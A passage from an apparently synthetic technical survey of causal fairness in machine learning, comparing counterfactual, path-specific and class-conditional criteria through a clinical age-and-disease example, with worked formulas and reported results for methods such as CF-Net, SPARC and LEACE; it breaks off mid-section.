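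Kusner and colleagues accept that a perfect predictor is unfair by their definition whenever the attribute causes the outcome. They have cases such as loans in mind. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default, a bank that forecasts default accurately passes the prejudice on, so it has some reason to aim at a different target. Diagnosis is different because a sick patient needs treatment whatever the cause of the illness. Nobody controls their age, but the way to make up for the bad luck of an age-related disease is to find and treat it. The moral intuition behind the criterion therefore counts against applying it to diagnosis.

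The criterion is more appealing when institutions hand out opportunities. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers two law-school applicants with equal grades, one of whom has a disability that severely limits study time. The disabled applicant would have had better grades without the disability, and the other would have had the same or worse grades with it. A fair predictor that gives higher scores for better grades, both actual and counterfactual, will rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

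Silva thinks a better objection is that the disability will still make law school harder after admission, just as prejudiced customers will still avoid a business after its owner gets a loan. He answers that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example by backing loans with public funds or making it easy to transfer between degree programmes. They could also use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme risks and the fair one to rank everybody else. But such arrangements would not help a patient whose disease goes undetected.

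The criterion suits decisions that should offset the attribute's influence on the outcome, but it fails for decisions that should depend on the outcome itself. This distinction does not exactly match the one between allocation and diagnosis, because a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by medical need also has to know who is sick. Defenders of the criterion can reply that age need not count as protected in this clinic, since the definition leaves that choice to people, or that a path-specific version could permit the influence that runs through disease. Either reply works, but only after someone has decided on other grounds that this influence is acceptable.

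### Counterfactual fairness and group criteria

Nobody can observe the same patient at two ages at once, so researchers have looked for group statistics that could test whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right statistic depends on the causal graph. Counterfactual invariance requires a prediction to stay the same when some irrelevant factor changes, and it is the same as counterfactual fairness if that factor is a protected attribute. It implies demographic parity when the features cause the outcome and a hidden common cause links the outcome to the attribute. It implies equalized odds when the outcome causes the features, as disease causes signs on an X-ray. In both cases, a predictor can satisfy the group criterion without being counterfactually invariant.

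Anthis and Veitch found three settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion, provided no causal effects cancel out exactly.

| Source of the link between attribute and outcome | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recording the outcome | Police detect more of the crimes committed by one racial group | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the outcome | Sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have the laboratory tests that put them in the data | Equalized odds |
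| Selection that depends on the predictors | A bank has records only of its own customers, whose finances and group affected their choice of bank | Calibration (a given prediction comes true equally often in every group) |

They tested this on census data about income, adding a simulated group and each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor averages the predictions a person would get as a member of each group. For each kind of bias, it met the matching criterion to within half a percentage point and missed the other two by between 8 and 82 points. When the bias came from recording errors, it was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from making a model fair can therefore come from testing it against faulty records.

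These results assume that the attribute does not cause the outcome, but in the clinic, age does cause disease. A fair model there does not satisfy equalized odds, even though disease causes the signs on the X-ray. If the model flags only patients with a susceptibility below 0.1, it catches all 10 sick younger patients but only 10 of the 40 sick older ones. It satisfies demographic parity, because it flags 10 patients in each group.

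Rosenblatt and Witter prove that this holds more generally. A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors, and if these are independent of the attribute, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same for a well-known case of graduate admissions, assuming that sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Under that assumption, a statistical test that rules out demographic parity also rules out counterfactual fairness.

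Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair, and conclude that the two criteria are "basically" the same. They define the background factor *U* as the predictor's output, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair by construction. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graph, but rejects the converse because naming a number *U* does not make it a cause of anything.

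His counterexample uses a score *X* that would be *X*₀ if the person belonged to group 0 and *X*₁ if the person belonged to group 1. Both are normally distributed, with correlation *ρ* across people. The predictor is the person's standard score within the group, *Ŷ* = (*X* − *μ*_A)/*σ*_A, where *μ*_A and *σ*_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But if somebody in group 0 has a standard score of *s*, the standard score they would have had in group 1 has mean *ρs* and variance 1 − *ρ*². It is certain to equal *s* only if *ρ* = 1, and *ρ* cannot be estimated from data because nobody has both scores.

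The clinic's figure of one quarter depends on the same kind of assumption, that a single susceptibility determines disease at both ages. If patients had two independent susceptibilities, one for each age, only 4 of the 40 sick older patients would also be sick if they were young. Any number from 0 to 10 is consistent with the observed disease rates.

Silva has the stronger argument if counterfactuals are supposed to describe real people. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem, the designer can choose a causal model that makes almost any predictor with equal rates look fair. In their experiment, however, converting standings within groups achieved demographic parity with a smaller error than Fair K and without any causal model. Fair Add did not achieve parity because its remainders still had different distributions across groups. A developer who wants only equal rates therefore has little reason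 to make the stronger causal assumptions.

### Objections to imagining a person in another group

It is often unclear which alternative person the criterion refers to. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses for the risk of reoffending. A white Bob might be the child of white parents, or his family might have been white for generations, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each version has a different record. Age raises a similar problem. Loftus and colleagues compare people at one moment, so the younger version of a 70-year-old patient is somebody who is 40 today, not the patient thirty years ago. This person cannot have smoked for fifty years, even if the patient has. The analyst has to decide whether to shorten the smoking history, and the decision affects the predicted disease. Stating the choice openly lets others criticise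 it, but does not make either answer correct.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a deeper objection. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one causal link and leave the rest of the graph as it was. The paper compares sex with Catholicism. An arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" implies that all Catholics could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead while Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a separate effect of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society, and that an analyst who changes a person's sex and treats the choice of a mathematics department as a separate effect has misunderstood what sex is.

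In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply a similar argument to theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If social relations and power create them, nobody can change one person's race while keeping those relations fixed. The remaining theory is that race is a biological trait, which they regard as scientifically outdated.

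Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They describe a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers who put different names on otherwise identical job applications change the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what perceived race is either. Silva rejects the inference that because race is complex, no aspect of it can be a cause.

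The name experiments show that perceived race can affect decisions, but they hold the applicant's schooling, income and neighbourhood fixed. Counterfactual fairness requires the analyst to work out how all of these would have differed, so the reply supports a narrower test than the one Kusner and colleagues propose. The objection is weaker for age in the clinic, because lung disease is a consequence of ageing, not part of what it means to be old.

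Unmeasured confounding can make the calculation wrong even when the category is clear. Suppose the clinic's older patients mostly live in a polluted district and nobody recorded where patients live. If they were young but lived in the same places, 20% of them might be sick, not 10%. With a single susceptibility, half of the sick older patients would then also be sick if young. An analyst who attributed the whole difference in disease rates to age would wrongly calculate a quarter. Group statistics may not reveal the mistake. Veitch and colleagues note that when a graph omits a common cause, predictions can be statistically independent of an attribute that still affects them.

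Selection can mislead in the same way. Loftus and colleagues describe police who find drugs more often on members of one race. Race might affect drug use, or race and hidden factors related to drug use might both affect whom the police stop, without race affecting drug use itself. Records of the people stopped don't show which explanation is correct, and the two imply different counterfactuals.

Kusner and colleagues concede that parts of any counterfactual model are untestable, and they recommend treating such models as provisional. If several models fit the data, a developer can require the predictor to be approximately fair under all of them. This guards against choosing the wrong model, but each added model may prevent the predictor from using further differences between patients.

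## Third view: only unfair causal pathways should be blocked

In a set of 4,526 graduate applications, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that women did slightly better than men after adjusting for department. A counterfactually fair policy would still have to cancel the influence of sex through department choice, because sex affected that choice and the choice affected the decision. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that this influence is not unfair, so a fair policy may leave it in place and block only the other influences of sex.

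A decision satisfies path-specific fairness if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair pathways only. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write this as

E[*D*_{Π,A,a′} | *W*] = E[*D* | *W*] for every group *a*′.

Here *D* is the decision, Π is the set of unfair pathways and *W* is a chosen set of facts about the person. On the left, variables respond along the pathways in Π as if the person belonged to group *a*′, and respond to the person's actual group along all other pathways. If Π contains every pathway and *W* contains everything the decision-maker observes, the condition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

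Their example is a college that admits students by race and test score. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect the test score directly (through coaching, for instance) and also through how well prepared the applicant is. The college accepts the influence through preparation but not the influence through coaching. The computation has four steps:

1. Change the applicant's race and work out the opportunities they would have had.
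2. Keep their preparation at its actual level.
3. Recompute the test score from the new opportunities and the actual preparation.
4. Make the decision from the new score and the actual race.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, find the same idea in American employment law. In 1996 a federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser take the last phrase to mean that the employee's job-related characteristics keep their actual values. On that reading, the legal test supports path-specific fairness more than counterfactual fairness, which lets those characteristics change too.

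The definition leaves people to decide which pathways are unfair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), for example, measures the harm along particular pathways and assigns that decision to institutions.

### Chiappa and Gillam's linear model

Chiappa and Gillam show how to correct a prediction when all effects are linear. Their model has a protected attribute *A*, a background variable *C*, two intermediate variables *M* and *L*, and an outcome *Y*. In the census data they study later, these are sex (0 for men and 1 for women), age and nationality, marital status, education and income. Without the constants, the equations are:

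- *M* = *m*_A*A* + *m*_C*C* + *ε*_M
- *L* = *l*_A*A* + *l*_C*C* + *l*_M*M* + *ε*_L
- *Y* = *y*_A*A* + *y*_C*C* + *y*_M*M* + *y*_L*L* + *ε*_Y

The small letters are the strengths of the effects, and the *ε* terms are background factors particular to each person. Suppose that people object to the direct influence of sex on the prediction and to its influence through marital status, but accept its influence through education. For a woman, the correction is:

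1. Marital status loses the contribution of sex: *M*_fair = *M* − *m*_A.
2. Education loses only what it inherited through marital status: *L*_fair = *L* − *l*_M*m*_A. The term *l*_A*A*, the direct effect of sex on education, stays.
3. The prediction drops its own sex term and uses the corrected values: *Ŷ*_fair = *y*_C*C* + *y*_M*M*_fair + *y*_L*L*_fair.

Altogether this subtracts *y*_A + *m*_A(*y*_M + *y*_L*l*_M), the effect of sex along the unfair pathways. For example, let *m*_A = 2, *l*_A = 3, *l*_M = 0.5, *y*_A = 1, *y*_M = 1 and *y*_L = 2, and take a woman with *C* = 0, *ε*_M = 1 and *ε*_L = 0.5.

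| | Uncorrected | Unfair pathways blocked | All pathways blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *L* | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Prediction | 14 | 9 | 3 |

The last column shows what counterfactual fairness would require. The difference between 9 and 3 comes entirely from the accepted effect of sex on education.

The correction fails if the equations are wrong. If the model omits some way that sex affects marital status, the estimated background factors will include the omitted effect and carry it into the "corrected" values. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the linear equations with neural networks and penalise any difference between the sexes in the inferred background factors, using the same kind of distance as LEOPARD.

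They tested this on a version of the Berkeley data that they had altered to discriminate against women. A predictor that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only the effect of department was 67.9% accurate. Their method, which is meant to match the second predictor, was 67.1% accurate, so it removed the added discrimination and lost little accuracy beyond what that required.

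### Constraints, resolving variables and proxies

Nabi and Shpitser adjust the model instead of each person's data. They search for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the unfair effect is zero or nearly zero, and use it for every prediction. But new people come from the real world, so some of their recorded characteristics already reflect the unfair influence. The method ignores those values and averages over the values the fair world would produce.

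Chiappa and Gillam object that this throws away information about the individual. They report that Nabi and Shpitser's constraint reduced accuracy from 82% to 72% in predicting whether people in the census data earn more than $50,000. Chiappa and Gillam's method scored 79.4% after 15,000 training steps, compared with 82.7% without the correction. After 20,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 74%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier, so its advantage depends on when training stops.

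Nabi and Shpitser also compared their constraint with dropping the protected attribute. They predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, and for illustration treated the influence of race through prior convictions as fair. An unconstrained model was 67.8% accurate, and changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct pathway multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting that multiple to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy to 66.4%, while dropping race reduced it to 64.0%. Dropping race may also leave the unfair effect in place. The researchers built an approximation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that does not use race, and found that race had a direct effect of 2.1.

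Kilbertus and colleagues label variables so that they don't have to judge every pathway separately. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept, such as department choice at Berkeley. From what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every pathway from the attribute to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. This rule is a causal version of demographic parity if there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds if the true outcome is the only resolving variable.

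From the benevolent viewpoint, every pathway is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. An analyst can change a proxy, as in the experiments with job applications, without defining what it would mean to change a person's race.

Their analysis also shows why removing an attribute can make this kind of fairness harder to achieve. Suppose *E* is a resolving variable and another feature is *X* = *αA* + *βE* + noise. A prediction that uses *X* reflects both the acceptable influence *βE* and the unacceptable influence *αA*. A model with access to *A* can subtract *αA* and keep the rest, but in this example a model without access has to give up *X* altogether.

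Statistics alone cannot show whether an unfair pathway is open. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal models that generate identical data. In the first model, the attribute affects a feature, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor uses that feature. In the second model, the attribute affects the outcome, which affects a different feature, and the best predictor combines that feature with the attribute. Both predictors give everyone the same scores, but if the first model's feature is resolving, only the first predictor is fair.

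### Signs of disease and age as a prior

In the chest X-ray graph, age affects the image both through disease and directly. The obvious way to apply path-specific fairness is to keep the route through disease and block the direct one. A model that bases its prediction on the signs of disease then passes the test, because changing a patient's age only along the direct route would make the chest look younger or older but leave the disease, its signs and the prediction the same. In the clinic, this model flags the 40 sick older patients and the 10 sick younger ones and makes no errors. Counterfactual fairness would not allow such a model.

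Blocking the direct route may require giving the model people's ages, so that it can subtract the direct effect of age from what it measures. The car insurer's model may need the driver's race for the same reason.

When a model uses age as a prior, it instead raises its estimate for older patients because older people are more often sick. Suppose the only sign of disease is a faint shadow that appears in 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at any age.

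| Clinic patients with the shadow | Sick | Healthy | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| Younger | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| All | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The shadow is equally strong evidence in both groups, since it triples the odds of disease in each. The results differ because the odds start at 40 to 60 for older patients and 10 to 90 for younger ones. A model that combines the shadow with age would flag the older patients and clear the younger ones, making 18 errors among these 60 people. A model that ignores age must treat all 60 alike and makes 30 errors. It also loses calibration by group, because it gives everyone a risk of 50%. But the model that uses age misses all six sick younger patients who have the shadow.

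Path-specific fairness, applied as above, rules out the age prior because information about age reaches the prediction without passing through the patient's own disease. This is true whether the model reads age from the patient's record or from the look of the ribs. But Jones and Glocker define the fairest model as the one that performs best on a hypothetical dataset without the unfair pathways. If biology explains why older people are sicker, the fairest model by this definition uses age, because that dataset still contains the difference in disease rates.

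The two approaches can agree that age's effect on disease is fair and still disagree about whether to use the disease rate at a patient's age as a prior. If the effect is fair, it is acceptable for older patients to receive more positive diagnoses when more of them are sick. It is a separate moral question whether a doctor or a model may infer one patient's illness from the illnesses of other people the same age. This question matters most when the image is ambiguous, because clear signs of disease make the prior almost irrelevant.

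Blocking useful pathways usually makes a model less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates the loss of accuracy from each pathway separately and reports that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a stronger result for decisions such as college admissions. For almost every policy that satisfies one of the common causal definitions of fairness, including path-specific fairness, there is another policy that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would prefer. This is a serious objection if fairness is supposed to serve those goals, but a weaker one for people who object to using a pathway whatever the results.

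### Present and future disease

The same instruction does not work for a forecast. A disease that a patient will develop in ten years cannot have affected today's X-ray, so no pathway from age to the prediction runs through it. If a developer named future disease as the only resolving variable, the rule would block every influence of age, just as it would with no resolving variable.

A developer of a forecasting model therefore has to name facts that already exist, such as early tissue damage or years of smoking, and decide whether age may influence the forecast through each. Nabi and Shpitser did this when they accepted prior convictions as a route to predicted reoffending. The developer must also decide separately whether age may influence the forecast directly. Two patients aged 45 and 75 may have equally clear X-rays today but very different risks over the next decade, because ageing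 will go on affecting their bodies. Forecasting the same risk for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

A sharper image can make the patient's age redundant in diagnosis by showing the disease itself. It could make age redundant in forecasting only if it captured everything through which ageing will later cause disease. Path-specific fairness can therefore reasonably block the direct influence of age on a diagnosis and allow it in a forecast.

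### SPARC and related methods

The methods above need a probability model of every variable that they correct, which is impractical for an image with many thousands of pixels. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, replace the causal goal with a statistical condition. They use the same graph as above and prove that the direct effect of an attribute is zero if the image is independent of the attribute among people with the same diagnosis. The direct effect of changing the group from *a* to *a*′ is

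Σ P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *x*) [P(*x* | *y*, *a*′) − P(*x* | *y*, *a*)] P(*y* | *a*),

summed over all images *x* and diagnoses *y*. Disease keeps the frequency it has in the actual group, P(*y* | *a*), and only the image's direct response to the attribute changes. If the image is independent of the attribute given the diagnosis, the bracket is always zero, and so is the sum.

This condition is class-conditional invariance applied to the image, so in practice SPARC serves the fourth of the five aims, removing only the information that the true outcome does not explain. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is stricter than path-specific fairness, because it also removes traces of the attribute that the classifier would not have used.

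During training, one network makes small changes to the X-ray, and a second predicts the protected attribute from the altered image and the true diagnosis. The first network learns to make these predictions less accurate while keeping the disease classifier accurate. Because the second network already has the diagnosis, hiding signs of disease would not make its predictions less accurate.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia, comparing patients under 60 with older ones. The table shows results before and after.

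| X-ray collection | Accuracy | AUROC | Gap in true-positive rates (points) | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 85.9% → 84.0% | 0.64 → 0.62 | 4.7 → 1.6 | 5.9 → 2.3 |
| CheXpert | 86.0% → 85.6% | 0.66 → 0.65 | 4.7 → 0.9 | 8.3 → 1.0 |

The gaps shrank and accuracy fell only slightly, but the classifiers' AUROC was low to begin with. The results also do not show that the models kept the causal pathway through disease. If pneumonia was more common in one age group, an accurate model that kept this pathway would still predict it more often in that group.

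Better evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew the size of each effect. SPARC reduced the direct effect from 0.284 to 0.027 and left the effect through disease almost unchanged, from 0.182 to 0.171. Adversarial training that ignored the diagnosis reduced the direct effect to 0.038 but also cut the effect through disease to 0.061. The simulated "image" was a single number, so the test confirms the principle but doesn't show that the method separates the two effects in real X-rays.

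*CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds generated images to the classifier's training data. Its image generator can change a patient's apparent age, sex or race while holding the disease fixed, or change the disease while holding the patient fixed. Compared with adding images generated from the disease label alone, this method reduced the largest difference in AUROC between ten-year age groups by 22% on X-rays from the collection used for training and by 36% on X-rays from another. Average AUROC rose slightly. Of these methods, CIPHER is the closest to editing named pathways in medical images, but it acts on all four pathways in its graph, including the fair ones. Equal AUROC also does not show that a pathway inside the classifier is closed.

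*Stride-Net* (2026) works on the representation, using a learned mask to separate disease features from demographic ones in chest X-rays. It then trains the disease features to be invariant to demographics, which is a broader goal than blocking one causal pathway.

### Pathways inside a network

Causal pathways connect named variables, such as age, marital status and disease, but each number in a representation may combine signs of disease and ageing in different proportions. To block only the direct pathway from age, a developer would have to know which parts of the representation come from disease and which from ageing, and how a given patient's image would change if the patient aged but the disease stayed the same.

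Recorded ages and diagnoses help, but Jones and Glocker point out that isolating the features caused by disease requires fairly strong assumptions. Diagnoses can also be unreliable. In one of their examples, software extracts them from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others. SPARC would treat the resulting errors as real differences in disease.

Another problem arises when one variable lies on both a fair and an unfair pathway. Suppose ageing stiffens the lungs, and stiff lungs both raise the risk of disease and look different on an X-ray. Keeping the route through disease requires using the patient's actual lung stiffness, but blocking the direct route requires using a younger person's. Nabi and Benkeser call such a variable a "recanting witness" in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), and state that data can determine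 the effect along a pathway only if no such variable exists. Measuring the stiffness would not solve the problem. SPARC's formula for the direct effect also assumes there is no recanting witness, though Brown and colleagues had already noted that age may affect disease and the image through other factors.

Nabi and Shpitser argue that when the data cannot determine an unfair effect, nobody can remove it without further assumptions, and that admitting failure is better than redrawing the graph until the problem disappears. They suggest blocking a larger set of pathways whose combined effect the data can determine, provided that the effects do not cancel out. For age, this might mean blocking all influence of lung stiffness on the diagnosis, including the part that runs through real disease. Alternatively, they suggest calculating upper and lower bounds on the unfair effect. *Partial Identification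 Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops this approach.

No one appears to have published evidence of blocking the direct route from age inside a medical image model while leaving the route through disease intact. A convincing test would need realistic simulated X-rays in which the researchers set the strength of both routes.

The problem is harder for language models, which neither SPARC nor CIPHER included in its experiments. A prompt may state a patient's age, or the model may infer it from a mention of retirement or a list of medicines, and the same internal numbers may represent it in every case. The model also answers many kinds of question. It may be fair for age to influence an answer about bone density but unfair for it to influence one about whom to hire, so a developer would need a separate causal graph for each use and a way to tell which one applies.

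## Fourth view: remove only what the outcome does not explain

A developer who cannot separate the causal pathways inside a network may still have a recorded age and diagnosis for each patient in the training data. With these, the developer can instead aim for class-conditional invariance, which means that the representation should contain no information about the attribute among people with the same true outcome. The representation may still contain information about the attribute that can be inferred from the outcome alone.

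In the clinic, a model that perfectly detects disease meets this condition, because its flag reveals no more about a patient's age than the diagnosis does. Complete erasure and counterfactual fairness would both rule out this model.

One reason to condition on the outcome is that the model will then cope better with a change of setting. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider X-rays for pneumonia, where the disease and the patient's sex both affect the image. Suppose a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups once the true diagnosis is fixed. Its average loss is

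Σ P(*y*)[P(*A* = 0 | *y*)*R*_{0,y} + P(*A* = 1 | *y*)*R*_{1,y}],

summed over both diagnoses *y*, where *R*_{a,y} is the average loss for people in group *a* with diagnosis *y*. Since *R*_{0,y} = *R*_{1,y}, the loss stays the same however the two groups are divided between the sick and the healthy.

For example, one model might miss 16% of sick patients in both age groups, while another might miss 10% of the older ones and 40% of the younger ones. If 40 of the clinic's 50 sick patients are older, each model misses 8. In a second clinic with 10 sick older patients and 40 sick younger ones, the first model still misses 8, but the second misses 17. Makar and D'Amour assume that neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other. The same assumption would be false for age and disease, but this calculation doesn't need it. The calculation does require that X-rays of people with the same diagnosis and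 age group look alike in both clinics.

A model can meet this statistical condition without being fair in the causal sense. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor comes to counterfactual invariance.

### CF-Net and normal ageing

In medical imaging, this aim grew out of the problem of confounding. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a network can score well by recognising old brains. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, designed CF-Net to prevent this. One part of the network turns a brain scan into a representation, a second part predicts the diagnosis from it, and a third, the adversary, predicts age. Training repeats three steps:

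1. Adjust the first two parts to reduce errors in diagnosis, using all participants.
2. Train the adversary, on healthy participants only, so that its estimates correlate as strongly as possible with true age.
3. Adjust the first part to weaken that correlation, again on healthy participants only.

The restriction to healthy participants matters because HIV, the disease in the first study, speeds up brain ageing. The HIV patients were also older on average, so if the adversary were trained on everybody, the network could hide age from it by discarding signs of HIV. Among healthy people, age shows only through normal ageing, so the network learns to ignore normal ageing and can keep signs of the extra ageing that HIV causes. It would probably still lose signs of any damage that looks exactly like normal ageing.

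Zhao and colleagues tested this on brain scans from 223 healthy people (mean age 45) and 122 HIV patients (mean age 51). They compared CF-Net with the same network without the adversary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on patients and on healthy people, and recall is the share of HIV patients the model identifies.

| Measure | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all participants | 71.6% | 74.1% |
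| Balanced accuracy, age-matched participants | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall, younger patients | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Recall, older patients | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Correlation of predicted with true age, healthy participants | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The ordinary network missed almost two thirds of the younger patients, apparently because it treated a young brain as evidence of health. CF-Net found many more of them but also produced some extra false alarms. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the age-matched participants but not for the whole group.

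The last row comes from a new age predictor that the researchers trained from scratch on the finished representations, which is a better test than the adversary's failure to predict age. A different kind of probe might still predict age better, a limit of adversarial training that *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also notes. The row covers only healthy people. CF-Net does not limit how much age information the representation carries among HIV patients, so it enforces only half of class-conditional invariance.

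The result can depend on which group the adversary is trained on. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. They wanted to remove the influence of puberty, which was more advanced in the girls. They could have trained the adversary on only the boys or only the girls, since sex does not vary within either group and so cannot be linked to puberty there. The table gives balanced accuracy.

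| Adversary trained on | All participants | Matched for puberty | Earlier puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Everybody | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Only the version trained on boys did better than the ordinary network in the matched group. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys were spread across all stages of puberty, whereas few girls were at an early stage. A developer who had trained on girls instead would have made the model worse at the task without making it fairer.

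A third study predicted a numerical outcome, children's bone age from hand X-rays, and tried to remove the influence of sex. The researchers trained the adversary on a resampled set of boys and girls with matching ages. The average error fell from 13.8 months to 11.2, while training the adversary on all the children made little difference. Zhao and colleagues warn that if everyone in one group is older than everyone in the other, no method can separate the effects of age and disease using the data alone.

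Other researchers have since looked for ways to discount age without hiding it. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) describes strict age invariance as often undesirable in medical imaging and proposes removing only the main age-related trend from training. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a statistical correction for age on a network that predicts heavy drinking from brain scans. Adding an artificial link between age and drinking to the training data lowered the network's AUROC on age-balanced test data from about 0.70 to 0.62. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only if the network and the correction used different data.

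### SPLINCE

A hospital that has only finished representations cannot use CF-Net, which has to train the network that produces them. LEACE works on finished representations but does not take the diagnosis into account. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which removes the attribute as LEACE does but leaves the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged.

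Let *δ* again be the difference between the mean representations of older and younger patients, and let *k* be the covariance between the representation and the diagnosis. Like LEACE, SPLINCE moves each patient along *δ*:

*z*′ = *z* − *t*(*z*)*δ*, where *t*(*z*) = *w*·(*z* − *m*).

The weights *w* must satisfy two conditions:

- *w*·*δ* = 1, which makes the two groups' means equal.
- *w*·*k* = 0, which preserves the covariance with the diagnosis, because the new covariance is *k* − (*w*·*k*)*δ*.

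SPLINCE uses the weights that change the representation least while satisfying both conditions. No solution exists if *k* and *δ* point in the same direction.

In the clinic, the first number in the representation is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. LEACE shrinks the difference between their averages to 0.88, and SPLINCE keeps it at 1. But SPLINCE stretches LEACE's output to do this, which also widens the gap between older and younger patients with the same diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.34. A linear model could undo the stretch by changing its weights. He and colleagues note that, for an attribute with two groups, an unregularised linear model retrained after either method makes the same predictions. SPLINCE can therefore help when the prediction layer stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights, but it does not recover information that LEACE has destroyed.

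### Why erasure overall and erasure within each diagnosis conflict

He and colleagues trace the difficulty to the target that both methods share. Let *q* be the share of patients who are sick, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₀ the shares of older patients among the sick and the healthy, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ the mean representations of the sick and the healthy. Let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the covariances between the representation and age group among the sick and among the healthy. The law of total covariance then gives

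Cov(*z*, *A*) = (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *qc*₁ + *q*(1 − *q*)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

The terms with *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure what the representation reveals about age among people with the same diagnosis. The last term comes from the diagnosis itself. In the clinic, *q* = 0.25, *ρ*₁ = 0.8 and *ρ*₀ = 0.4, and the split is:

| Source of covariance with age | First number (disease) | Second number (age) |
|---|---|---|
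| Within each diagnosis | 0 | 0.22 |
| Through the diagnosis | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.075 | 0.25 |

The disease number covaries with age only because older patients are sicker. LEACE must bring the total covariance with age to zero, so it has to alter the disease number too.

The same equation shows that, when age and disease are associated, a developer can't have both kinds of erasure and keep the linear signal for the disease. Linear guardedness over the whole population makes the left side zero, and linear guardedness within each diagnosis makes *c*₀ and *c*₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. Since *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₀ differ, *μ*₁ must then equal *μ*₀, so no linear model can predict the disease better than a constant guess.

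The conflict remains even if the eraser is nonlinear. If the representation is independent of age both overall and within each diagnosis, the earlier argument about linear scores applies to every function of the representation, so each function has the same average among the sick as among the healthy. The representation therefore has the same distribution in both groups and is useless for diagnosis.

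Erasing an attribute across the whole population can still leave it detectable among people with the same diagnosis, even if the attribute and the outcome are unrelated. He and colleagues give an example with two fair coins, one for the attribute and one for the outcome, and a representation that records only whether they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the outcome can work out the attribute exactly.

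### Task-conditional LEACE

The remedy He and colleagues propose is to remove the covariance within each diagnosis and leave the part that comes from the diagnosis. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, uses the formula

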